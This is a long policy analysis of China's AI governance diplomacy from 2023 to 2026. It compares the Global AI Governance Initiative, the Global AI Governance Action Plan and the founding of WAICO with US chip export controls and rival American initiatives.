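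China's quarrel with Washington is concentrated in a single clause of the Global AI Governance Initiative. The clause begins with the principle that every country should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", regardless of its size, power or "social system". The term "social system" covers China's one-party state. The word "develop" also matters, because a country that can only rent an American model is using AI without developing it. Beijing does not explain whether an equal right to develop AI includes a right to buy the necessary chips from foreign suppliers.

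The same clause opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development. Sullivan had come close to drawing such a line between democracies and autocracies in his Georgetown speech, when he contrasted the democratic world with "the world's major autocracies" and called the G7, a group of rich democracies, the "steering committee of the free world". He also promised that the United States would not divide the world into "rigid blocs". Under the Chinese wording, a small group is objectionable only if it obstructs others. The clause would therefore allow a few friendly governments to share safety tests, provided they withheld nothing from other countries.

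The Global AI Governance Initiative then opposes barriers and supply-chain disruption caused by "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". In Chinese diplomacy, unilateral coercive measures are sanctions that one country or group imposes without authority from the UN Security Council. The American chip controls were unilateral. The Commerce Department used that word for them in 2022 and said it would replace them with multilateral controls if other governments agreed. It is less clear whether they were coercive. Coercion usually means pressure to change behaviour, but Washington wanted to keep the chips from China and named no concession that would have persuaded it to allow their sale.

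As a remedy, China proposes that countries share knowledge about AI and make the technology available to the public "under open-source terms", which would limit any monopoly of benefits. In October 2023 the best-known open-weight models came from the American company Meta, so the proposal did not yet promote Chinese products. Another clause calls for joint work to stop terrorists, extremists and organised criminals from misusing AI. This is in tension with the open-source proposal, because a developer cannot choose who downloads an open-weight model, and Beijing does not try to reconcile the two.

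The safety proposals take up at least as much of the text. China proposes that governments promote testing "based on AI risk levels" and manage systems in tiers. Under such a scheme, regulators demand more of systems that could do more harm. A translation tool might need only a basic check, while a model that could help design weapons would face much more demanding tests. China does not define the levels, name the testers or say what should happen to a system that fails.

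Under the Initiative, developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", with no exception for commercial pressure or national rivalry. They should also make their systems more explainable and predictable, improve their data, and build technology that people can review, monitor and trace. These are serious requirements, and nobody knows how to guarantee human control of much more capable systems. The Initiative contains no instructions for a laboratory that cannot comply.

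The wording on institutions is more cautious. China supports "discussions" within the UN framework on establishing an international body to govern AI and help coordinate work on development, security and governance, but the text does not specify the body's powers, budget or voting rules. In a related clause, China calls for wide participation, decisions by consensus and a "gradual approach", with respect for differences between national policies. It also wants developing countries to have a greater say and to receive help with AI and its governance.

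The initiative's remaining clauses would be less contentious. It calls for AI to serve human well-being and sustainable development. It also says that suppliers should obey the laws of the countries they sell to, which for Beijing also means that a foreign chatbot in China must follow Chinese censorship. Under the initiative, nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's affairs, and countries, "especially major countries", should be prudent about military AI. It calls on governments to protect personal data, prevent discrimination, set up ethical review and use AI to reduce the risks of AI.

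### Which clauses would support a halt

A government that wanted to stop frontier AI development could cite much of this in making its case to Beijing. Its best argument would be the clause on human control, because if a laboratory cannot show that it would control a more powerful model, the only sure way to honour the clause is not to build one. Governments could use risk tiers to turn that argument into regulation, by putting the most dangerous models in a tier where training has to stop. Inspectors would need the monitoring and tracing that China recommends. A UN body could give the decision a legitimacy that a group of allies could not. China's demand for "equal rules for all countries" is compatible with a cap on training, as long as the cap also applies to American laboratories.

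An opponent of a halt would first cite the equal right to develop AI, which a halt would at least suspend. The call for open-source release is another obstacle, since a halt would be very hard to enforce if developers could keep publishing powerful models for anyone to modify. Requiring consensus would let a single determined country block an agreement, and an emergency stop is the opposite of a gradual approach. If the United States and its allies tried to overcome this resistance by refusing chips to countries that stayed outside the agreement, they would face opposition to exclusive groups and unilateral coercive measures.

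Most of these objections concern who decides on a halt and how they enforce it. The right to develop and the commitment to open source would still complicate a halt that everyone negotiated, but China could accept limits on both without contradicting the rest of the document. The Initiative would be much harder to reconcile with a text that Western allies wrote alone and backed with a chip embargo.

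The foreign ministry's list of core components is weak evidence of its priorities in October 2023, because any summary leaves things out. The list covers exclusive groups, risk-level testing, help for developing countries and the UN institution, but omits human control and monopolies. The first omission is relevant to anyone planning to appeal to the human-control clause.

### How well the charge fits the controls

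The best American evidence for the Chinese charge is *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), a speech given at a technology summit on 16 September, three weeks before the first rules. Sullivan said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", trying to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Under the new policy, any slowing of a rival counts as a gain, whereas the old one had allowed a rival to advance as long as America advanced too.

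Commerce officials tied the October controls to Sullivan's remark in a public briefing on 13 October 2022, according to another law firm's note, Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). One commenter on the 2022 rules complained that Washington would struggle to keep such a lead if it alienated its allies. The bureau replied in October 2023 that the controls were consistent with the policy Sullivan had described and addressed current security threats from China.

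The bureau told another commenter that it had intended to restrict "key gateway items" that Chinese companies needed and China could not make. Such controls work only while the buyer has no other supplier. In 2022 the bureau also wrote that it wanted to limit China's ability to develop AI for uses contrary to American interests, which sounds narrower than limiting Chinese AI in general. But the presumption of denial applied to a Chinese online retailer as well as to a weapons laboratory. The bureau said that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which encourages civilian industry and the armed forces to share technology, made it hard to identify a purely civilian buyer. That reason is plausible, but the controls still kept the best chips from nearly all Chinese companies.

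US officials reply that the controls are narrow and concern military use. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in October 2023 that they kept a "clear focus on military applications". The bureau denied that they were "protective trade measures" and pointed out that it had not restricted most trade with China. American companies' complaints give this some support. Commenters warned that sales in China paid for research at home, and that foreign manufacturers would redesign their products to avoid American parts. A government that only wanted to enrich its own chip companies would probably not have cut them off from such a large market.

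The military case has a gap, though, because one commenter cited research suggesting that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips, which the rules would barely affect. The bureau accepted that some weapons do not need the most advanced chips, but insisted that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons do. By 2023 it was also citing what frontier AI might do for an army in the future. That danger should be taken seriously, but the same models have many civilian uses, so a control based on it can never be purely military.

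It is also doubtful that the controls stayed within a "small yard". The 2023 rule covered chips with a third of the original processing score if their performance density was high enough, and it applied to many more countries. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that controls first presented as narrow gradually took in large parts of the chip and advanced computing industries. A commentary from CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, finds a contradiction in the policy, which tried to transform technology competition with China without upsetting the world economy. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* argues instead that the controls are too weak, because smugglers can get around the paperwork by relabelling shipments in a rented warehouse. Much of the 2023 expansion was a response to evasion, and gaps in enforcement do tend to lead to broader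 controls, but the effect on Chinese buyers is the same whatever the reason.

American officials' own words support the Chinese charge about access to chips. They wanted the largest possible lead and withheld the technology China needed to reduce it. The complaint about exclusive groups fits less well at this stage. Washington consulted allies about the 2022 rules but imposed them alone, although Sullivan was also working with friendly governments on technology standards. The charge that the United States wanted to keep AI's benefits from the rest of the world has the least support. In 2022 the new chip test applied only to exports to China, and after the 2023 extension most countries could still buy the chips, either freely or with a licence the bureau expected to grant.

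## November 2023 to 2025: the United Nations campaign and the Global AI Governance Action Plan

Two weeks after Xi Jinping announced the Initiative, Chinese officials presented it at a summit hosted by one of Washington's closest allies. Over the next two years they built on its complaints in a United Nations resolution, a training programme, a 13-point plan and a proposal for a new international organisation. They often worded these documents more mildly than their speeches to win other governments' support.

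### Bletchley Park

The British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Its decision to invite China was unpopular with many of its supporters. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) reports that Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to her successor Rishi Sunak urging him to reconsider.

Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, told the summit that countries of any size had "equal rights to develop and use AI", according to Reuters, and offered to help build an international mechanism for governing the technology. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported that his delegation promoted the Initiative and asked for developing countries to have more say.

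China then joined the European Union and 27 other countries, including the United States, in agreeing to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The governments warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or because people failed to control them. They also welcomed policies to help developing countries build up their AI capacity. The declaration did not require any laboratory to slow down, so China gave up little by agreeing to it. But it shows that China was willing to endorse a warning about frontier AI at a Western summit, about two weeks after Washington had tightened the chip controls.

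On the second day a smaller group of governments met leading AI companies to discuss testing models for safety. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union. It does not list China, or India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, which had also joined the declaration. A Chinese diplomat could reasonably complain that everyone had discussed principles but mostly rich American allies had discussed the practical work. But the group was hardly exclusive in the Initiative's sense, since it obstructed nobody's AI development.

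### Two resolutions in New York

The United States brought an AI resolution to the UN General Assembly before China did. The US ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had been working since December 2023 to win China's support for the resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). American diplomats accepted comments from 120 countries. They added language, at the request of developing countries, on the threat to jobs and on electricity and broadband as conditions for fair access. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 21 March 2024 with 123 co-sponsors, including China.

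China's own resolution, on capacity-building, followed on 1 July. The Assembly adopted both by consensus, meaning no country asked for a vote, and neither is binding. The General Assembly record shows that China's draft began with 28 sponsors, including Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Zambia, and several governments under American sanctions, such as Cuba, Iran and Syria, but no Western country. Another 115 countries signed on later, including the United States, Britain and Japan, bringing the total to 143. India and Mexico did not sponsor the resolution.

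To get that many sponsors, China accepted a text that contained very little of its quarrel with Washington. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) refers to equal "opportunities" to develop and use AI, where the Initiative referred to equal "rights", and mentions intellectual property rights directly afterwards. Under the resolution, rich countries should transfer technology "on mutually agreed terms", so an owner can refuse. The resolution excludes military uses, recognises risks as well as benefits in open-source AI, and does not mention monopolies, exclusive groups or unilateral coercive measures.

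China did get one useful phrase from the resolution, which calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, began using it the same day. Lederer (2024), in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*, reports that Fu thanked the United States for its "positive role" and then attacked a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Fu said American actions did not foster an inclusive business environment and that the rule would divide the world over AI standards.

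Washington could read the sentence differently and say that refusing a sale it thought would strengthen a rival's army was a security measure, not discrimination. Both governments could therefore sponsor the same sentence without settling their dispute over chips. The Treasury finished its investment rule at the end of October. China's commerce ministry replied that the White House had "overstretched the concept of national security", according to *China against latest US' restrictive investment measures* (Wang Keju, 2024) in China Daily.

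### Workshops and a Group of Friends

The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) came out on 4 July, at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai and three days after the UN resolution. Its wording is much closer to the Initiative's. It calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities and equal rules", asks countries to avoid technical barriers, opposes "discriminatory and exclusive data training", and supports the UN as the main channel for governing AI. The declaration is written as a series of agreements ("we agree", "we will"), but it names no governments that agreed to it and Washington had no vote on it, so it is better evidence of China's aims than of other countries' consent.

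Within two months of the UN resolution, China held a workshop in Shanghai with the UN Secretariat to put it into practice, and nearly 40 countries took part. On 25 September 2024 China and Zambia hosted a meeting at UN headquarters for representatives of more than 80 countries and international organisations. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told them that AI "should not and must not become a tool for maintaining hegemony", in a speech the ministry published as *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024). China had left this complaint out of the resolution less than three months earlier.

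Wang also announced an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN* reproduces the plan's five goals, which cover infrastructure, industry, training, data and safety, and its ten actions for China. In most of the ten, China said only that it was "ready" to act, for example by building joint laboratories, cooperating on models for farming and health care, or sharing its methods for testing AI. The firmest promise, and the only one with a number, was to hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. China did not name a budget or promise a specific quantity of chips or computing time.

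The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which Wang had proposed in the same speech, held its first meeting at the UN on 3 December 2024. At the UN, a group of friends is an informal set of countries that support a cause. China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* counts the United States, France and Britain among the more than 80 countries that attended. The United States did not have to attend, though going to a first meeting is a small commitment.

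In late November 2024, the US Chamber of Commerce told its members to expect restrictions on as many as 200 more Chinese chip companies. In *MOFCOM Regular Press Conference (November 28, 2024)* (2024), He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce, objected to "overstretching the concept of national security" and abusing export controls. "Overstretching" national security was by then a stock phrase in the ministry's replies. Washington issued new chip controls on 2 December, the day before the Group of Friends met.

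### Chips and the American plan in 2025

US chip controls had so far been aimed mainly at China. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let a small group of close allies buy advanced AI chips freely while capping how many most other countries could buy. The rule gave real support to what had been the weakest part of Beijing's case, the charge that Washington wanted to keep AI's benefits for its friends. That support lasted only until May, when the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply.

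The same month, the Commerce Department warned companies worldwide about using advanced Chinese chips, particularly Huawei's Ascend processors. China's commerce ministry called the guidance "unilateral bullying" and said it would distort the market, even after Washington revised the wording, according to Gulf Times' *China urges US to cease discriminatory measures*. Earlier disputes were about what China could buy, but this one was also about what companies in other countries, such as Malaysia, could buy from China. The Chinese complaint is stronger in this case because a warning against Chinese chips does nothing to keep American technology away from the Chinese army. American officials argued that Huawei had probably used American technology to make the chips in breach of US rules.

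Washington also reversed its policy on sales to China. In April it began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 rules, and in July it told the company that it would grant licences. *Intelligent everything*, a paper from Australia's United States Studies Centre, reports that the Chinese government later told its largest AI companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, not to buy Nvidia chips, citing security concerns.

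On 23 July 2025 President Trump published America's AI Action Plan. Reuters described it as an attempt to keep the American lead over China by greatly expanding AI exports to allies, as quoted in *总部考虑设在上海,欢迎各国参与筹备,中国倡议建立世界AI合作组织* (Wang and Wen, 2025), a report in the Chinese-language Global Times. Trump also signed orders to loosen regulation and supply more energy to data centres. Washington now wanted other countries to buy American AI, which was a change from January and put the American and Chinese governments in direct competition for the same customers.

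China published its own plan three days later. It is unlikely to have written 13 points on subjects from chips to women's rights in that time as a response to Trump, and its annual AI conference in Shanghai was already due to open on 26 July. But the timing made the two plans easy to compare, and Chinese officials had no reason to discourage the comparison.

### What the Action Plan proposes

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) is more about development than danger, and only one of its 13 points is mainly about safety. Almost every sentence describes what "we need to" do or what "we" support, without deadlines or penalties.

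**Infrastructure.** The plan calls for faster construction of clean power, networks, data centres and "intelligent computing power". It asks countries to help the Global South (loosely, developing countries) in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". It also proposes a unified system of standards for computing power. A cap on computing power would also require an agreed way to measure it, but nothing in the plan suggests that the standards are meant for this.

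**Open ecosystems.** China wants cross-border open-source communities, shared technical documentation, and compatible products. The Initiative had called for open-source AI without explaining how to keep it from terrorists and criminals. The Action Plan goes a little further by proposing safety guidelines for open-source communities and limiting the free flow of technology resources to "non-sensitive" ones. An American official could accept this wording and still argue that advanced chips are sensitive.

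The plan supports a "lawful, orderly and free flow of data" and perhaps a global platform for sharing it. The words "lawful" and "orderly" considerably limit "free" because they allow for laws like China's that restrict what data may leave the country. Under the plan, developers would also use more varied data to reduce bias and protect cultural diversity.

China proposes to write technical standards through established bodies, namely the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. China already takes part in all three, which partly answers its own complaint about exclusion from rule-making. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025), a summary by the main American standards institute, singles out these proposals without objecting to them.

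**Safety.** Under the plan, governments would assess risks promptly, manage AI systems by category and tier, build a system for testing them, share information about threats, and prepare for emergencies. They would also spend more on research to make AI safer and easier to understand. Many Western safety researchers would agree with every item. But the plan sets no level of danger at which a developer should stop, and it replaces the Initiative's demand that AI always remain under human control with the vaguer term "controllability". A government hoping to persuade Beijing to join a halt would do better to quote the 2023 Initiative.

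The Global AI Governance Action Plan calls for the UN to be "the main channel" for AI governance. It supports two new UN mechanisms, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue in which governments would discuss how to govern AI. This is more specific than in 2023, when China supported only "discussions" about a future institution, but the plan still provides only for advice and discussion.

The plan encourages "leading countries in AI" to help developing countries build capacity through infrastructure, laboratories, training and data sets. It also suggests platforms through which countries would recognise each other's safety assessments. This could save a small country from testing every foreign model itself, if it trusted the country that did the testing.

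The remaining points cover the use of AI in industry and public services, its energy and water consumption, and dialogue between companies and researchers. One is a request that public bodies respect patents and software copyrights. The Initiative's call for restraint in military AI does not appear.

### Where the attack on monopoly went

The Action Plan omits the Initiative's strongest language, but Premier Li Qiang, China's second most senior official, used it when he opened the conference on the day the plan came out. Bloomberg, in a report carried by the South African news site TechCentral, quoted him as saying that "if we engage in technological monopoly, controls and restrictions", AI would become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Li did not name the United States, but Cyprus Mail's *China's premier Li proposes global AI cooperation organisation* (2025) reports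 that he complained of too few AI chips and of limits on exchanges of talent.

| Subject | The Initiative, October 2023 | The Action Plan, July 2025 | Li's speech, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rights | Equal rights to develop and use AI | No such right; help for countries to develop AI suited to their conditions | Equal rights to use AI |
| Blocs | Opposes "exclusive groups" | Nothing | Warns of an "exclusive game" |
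| Monopoly and sanctions | Opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures | "Reduce and remove technology barriers" | Warns against monopoly, controls and restrictions |
| Human control | AI always under human control | "Safety and controllability" | AI must remain a tool that humans control |
| Institutions | Discussions on a body within the UN framework | The UN as main channel, with a panel and a dialogue | A new global AI cooperation organisation |

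The row on equal rights relies partly on a paraphrase. Reuters, in a report carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, wrote that Li wanted all countries and companies to have equal rights to use AI. He may also have mentioned developing it. China had certainly not given up its claim to equal rights in developing AI, because Fu Cong had spoken in May 2025 of developing countries' right to "develop and utilize AI on an equal footing", as Zhang (2025) reported for China Daily.

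The softer text probably reflects its intended audience. China published the plan in the name of an international conference, whose opening drew representatives of more than 40 countries and international organisations. Many of those governments buy American technology and would not want to be associated with an attack on Washington. Premier Li, speaking for his own government, did not have this constraint. He made the accusation the same day, so Beijing had clearly not dropped it.

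Chinese outlets reported little of this in English. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025) and CGTN's *Premier Li Qiang* (2025) both cover Li's remarks on human control, open source and the Global South but omit those on monopoly and the chip shortage. Bloomberg and Reuters put the warning near the top of their stories. Short reports leave things out, so the omission may mean little, but it is odd that foreign agencies did more than China's own to publicise the premier's complaint.

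### The proposal for a new organisation

Li also proposed what became the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China was "tentatively considering" Shanghai for the headquarters, according to Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025).

The Chinese government gave the organisation three aims: to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, to help the Global South build its capacity, and to gradually produce a framework of rules and standards with broad support. The first aim is commercial, since a platform that introduces buyers to suppliers would suit Chinese companies and compete with the American export drive that Trump had announced three days earlier.

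China called WAICO a useful supplement to the UN and insisted it would not be a rival. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said China would support the UN "in playing the core role" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, 2025). But a separate organisation in Shanghai would give China much more influence than it has over a UN body in New York or Geneva. Li himself had argued for common rules because AI governance looked "fragmented", as Cao (2025) reported in *Nation helps to boost AI development, governance*. Another organisation could easily add to the fragmentation, particularly if the United States stayed out.

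China invited every country to help prepare for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but as of July 2025 it had not said who would pay, how members would vote or whether they would have to follow the organisation's standards. Asia Times later described the proposal as vague. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement a year after the proposal, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

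### A real offer, or a way to gather votes?

On a generous reading, China offered something to countries that had received little. The group that discussed safety testing at Bletchley had no member from Africa or Latin America. China gave such countries a resolution about their own needs, a place in the Group of Friends and some training. In September 2025, the foreign ministry added an *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) to the programme. In October, China held another workshop for foreign participants, at East China Normal University (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Workshop on AI capacity building held in Shanghai*, 2025). China Daily also cites working projects abroad, including a large model for Brazil's electricity grid and a translation system that rescuers used after the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar.

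Sceptics see the campaign as a search for diplomatic support. Lingua Sinica's *AI Global Forum*, an online record of China's international outreach, says that "friendship" in Chinese diplomacy usually implies that the friend will accommodate China's core interests. It adds that Chinese officials use "fairness and inclusiveness" and "multilateralism" to promote state-centred governance over norms that stress individual rights. Fu Cong's remarks in July 2024 fit this reading well, since he used the resolution against an American rule within hours of the resolution's adoption.

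Each reading explains part of the record, and a government can train foreign officials while hoping for their gratitude. The sceptics' case is weaker on the votes. China removed from its resolution nearly everything that would have forced a country to choose sides, and the United States then sponsored it. The 143 sponsors endorsed help for developing countries, and China did not ask them to vote against chip controls.

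Developing countries' own comments were mostly about help. Prudence Kaoma, a senior Zambian finance official, told the Group of Friends that she expected it to narrow the AI divide and support the UN's role. Chola Milambo, Zambia's ambassador to the UN, credited China with building an international consensus that had benefited developing countries, according to Emirates7, a news site in the United Arab Emirates. He mentioned climate change and public health as problems AI could help solve. Zambia was China's partner in the campaign, so its praise is unsurprising, and two of its officials cannot speak for the Global South. A Bolivian newspaper came closer to Beijing's language when it wrote that WAICO was meant to stop AI becoming the property of a few countries and companies, but this was an editor's description rather than a government's position.

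The changes these countries requested to the American resolution in March 2024, before China had put forward its own, are better evidence of what they wanted. They asked for the text to recognize that AI threatens jobs and that people need electricity and broadband before they can use it. American chip controls had not caused either problem, and ten workshops would do little to solve them.

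## January to early September 2026: a new organization and complaints of a technology blockade

Twenty-nine countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, almost a year after Premier Li Qiang proposed it. While China was recruiting members, the United States was extending its restrictions from chips to AI models. In June, US limits cut off foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models, and all year American companies and officials accused Chinese laboratories of copying American models through distillation. Chinese officials complained of a technological blockade and increasingly blamed companies as well as governments.

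### The founding of WAICO

A month before the signing, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said all parties were welcome to join, according to China Daily's *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026). Wang signed the founding agreement for China. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) names only Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the other signatories. The ministry said the 29 countries became founding members by signing. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

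Asia Times, summarising Chinese state media and commentators, wrote that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations at the Shanghai conference. These are almost certainly the 29 founders without China. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* includes a regional breakdown from Reuters that also adds up to 28, so the breakdown seems to leave out China.

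Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brought the total to 37. Representatives of 37 countries also attended an AI workshop in Beijing in September, but that is a separate count.

| Region | Signed 16 July | Signed 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
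| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Africa | 10 countries, including Cameroon and Ethiopia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Asia | 13 countries, including China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |

Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) names the two African founders. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice by a communications body of post-Soviet states, names several of the Central Asian founders.

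The United States, Canada, Britain and every member of the European Union stayed out of WAICO, as did most of the conference's guests. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations came to Shanghai. The 143 sponsors of China's 2024 UN resolution are a better comparison, because they show how many governments would support the cause when doing so required nothing of them. About a quarter as many had joined WAICO by the end of July, though two weeks is a short time for a government to decide on a treaty.

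### Rules and powers

Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. It sits outside the UN system, but its members commit to the purposes of the UN Charter. Konstantinos Magliveras, a Greek professor of international law, notes that Article 5 creates only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat, and that Article 6 makes the Council the decision-maker (Magliveras (2026)). The Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that the Council may also admit observers and set up working groups.

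In its summary of the agreement, the foreign ministry did not explain how the Council votes or who pays. China's control over the organisation will depend on these details. If each member has one vote and a majority is enough, the smaller members could outvote China. If decisions require consensus, which China preferred in the 2023 Initiative, any member, including China, could block them. China is the host and has by far the largest economy among the known members, so it will probably pay the most, and staff in Shanghai may therefore find it hard to ignore its wishes.

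WAICO has no known power to limit dangerous AI. RCC lists its main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source AI. Its objectives include promoting "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI, but nothing RCC lists would let it cap a training run, inspect a data centre or make a laboratory withdraw a model. Even with such powers, it could not restrain American laboratories while the United States stayed outside the organization.

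Magliveras sees more potential in WAICO. He argues that it could produce legally binding principles or guidelines without a new treaty, and that the UN would then find it hard to exclude the organisation from UN discussions on AI. If UN experts drafted a legal instrument, he expects they would have to build on WAICO's work. This is possible, but only if members agree to bind themselves, and many joined for help with development. A working group on safety tests seems a more likely start.

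### Is WAICO itself a bloc?

China has opposed "exclusive groups" since 2023, so critics could reasonably ask whether it has now founded one in WAICO. Under the Initiative, a group is objectionable if it obstructs other countries' AI development, and so far WAICO does not fit that description. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a summary on a site about Chinese policy, describes it as open to all sovereign states, which is consistent with Wang Yi's invitation. Any non-member state can become an observer with the Council's approval. No account of the agreement mentions a duty to withhold technology.

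The membership is also too mixed to be a simple anti-American alliance. Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Iran are under heavy American sanctions, but Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam do a lot of business with the United States and would lose a lot by choosing sides.

WAICO could serve China's interests even if it is open to all countries. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments published at Stanford University, Kendra Schaefer, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, calls it a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way of moving developing countries onto Chinese AI technology. She thinks the offer may attract countries that cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules that others wrote. But she notes that China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance bodies had little success, and she wants to see a broader range of members before she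 is convinced by WAICO. In September the Global Times paraphrased the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning as saying that China had established WAICO, which is historically accurate but an odd way to describe an organisation that belongs to 37 governments.

Beijing does not recognise Taiwan as a state and would surely refuse it membership in an organisation of "sovereign states", although Taiwanese factories make most of the world's best AI chips.

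Zheng (2026) reports in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, for the German broadcaster DW, that observers see WAICO as an answer to Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. Pax Silica is closer to what the Initiative condemns, because countries that control a supply chain can refuse to supply others. WAICO's members, apart from China, have few chips or frontier models to withhold, so its good record partly reflects weakness. WAICO would begin to look like an exclusive bloc if China reserved its best models for members, or if members adopted technical standards that kept American products out.

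### What Xi said in Shanghai

Xi Jinping gave the conference's opening speech on 17 July, his first in person at the event. News reports summarised one line as a demand that no single country should dominate AI, and DW used that wording in a photo caption. In the full bilingual text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) called for countries to develop AI together, like an orchestra playing a symphony, and not as "a solo performance by a single country". The Chinese word for "solo performance" is 独奏 (*duzou*), an instrumental solo.

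The paraphrase is harsher than the original, because a soloist only plays alone, while a dominant country controls others. Xi was also leading into praise for WAICO, so the line helped promote membership in the organization, which is based in Shanghai. He did not name the United States, and he never used the words "hegemony" or "monopoly" in the speech.

His sharper criticism came in a passage on safety. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. In the same paragraph, he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. The commerce ministry had regularly made the first complaint since at least 2024, and here the head of state made it in a speech to foreign governments. Xi accepted that AI is dangerous but denied that the danger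 justifies American restrictions, and a Chinese negotiator could use both points in responding to a Western safety proposal.

Specialists gave more attention to the first half. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that Xi had never been known to mention "loss of control" (失控, *shikong*) as a risk specific to AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noticed that he spoke early and prominently about "inherent and secondary" risks, whereas Chinese leaders had usually left safety to the end. She connects the change to the quality of Chinese models, since a government whose companies are near the frontier has more reason to worry about what frontier models can do. Officials use "control" to mean political control and cybersecurity as well as control over a machine's behaviour, and Arcesati does not think the speech shows that the leadership shares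 Western researchers' fear of AI with the wrong goals.

Xi also promised developing countries that over five years China would provide 5,000 places on AI training courses, bring an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries, and develop AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. This is much more than the ten workshops China promised in 2024. But the training places average only 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, and Xi did not promise any quantity of chips or computing time.

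Johanna Costigan, DigiChina's editor-at-large, points out that officials in Washington may dismiss such language but are not its intended audience. Most countries have no frontier AI laboratory, so an offer of protection from exclusion probably means more to their governments.

### From "major countries" to "a handful of enterprises"

Chinese officials changed how they described the monopolist several times during 2026. On 5 June Mao Ning said that AI should not belong to major countries, still less be "dominated by contest and rivalry", Xinhua reported. Taken literally, this included China, which calls itself a major country. On 17 June Zhou Haibing, deputy head of China's main planning agency, rejected "closed and exclusive development models" as well as technological monopolies. That description fits American companies that keep their model weights secret better than it fits the US government.

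On 16 July, the day of the WAICO signing, the foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China opposed drawing ideological lines and "imposing technological blockades", according to Sputnik's *China Opposes Technical Blockade in AI* (2026). In the Initiative, China had objected to exclusive groups as well as ideological lines. Lin may have left out exclusive groups because it would have been awkward to denounce them on the day China founded a group, but a short translation in a Russian state outlet is thin evidence that he did so on purpose.

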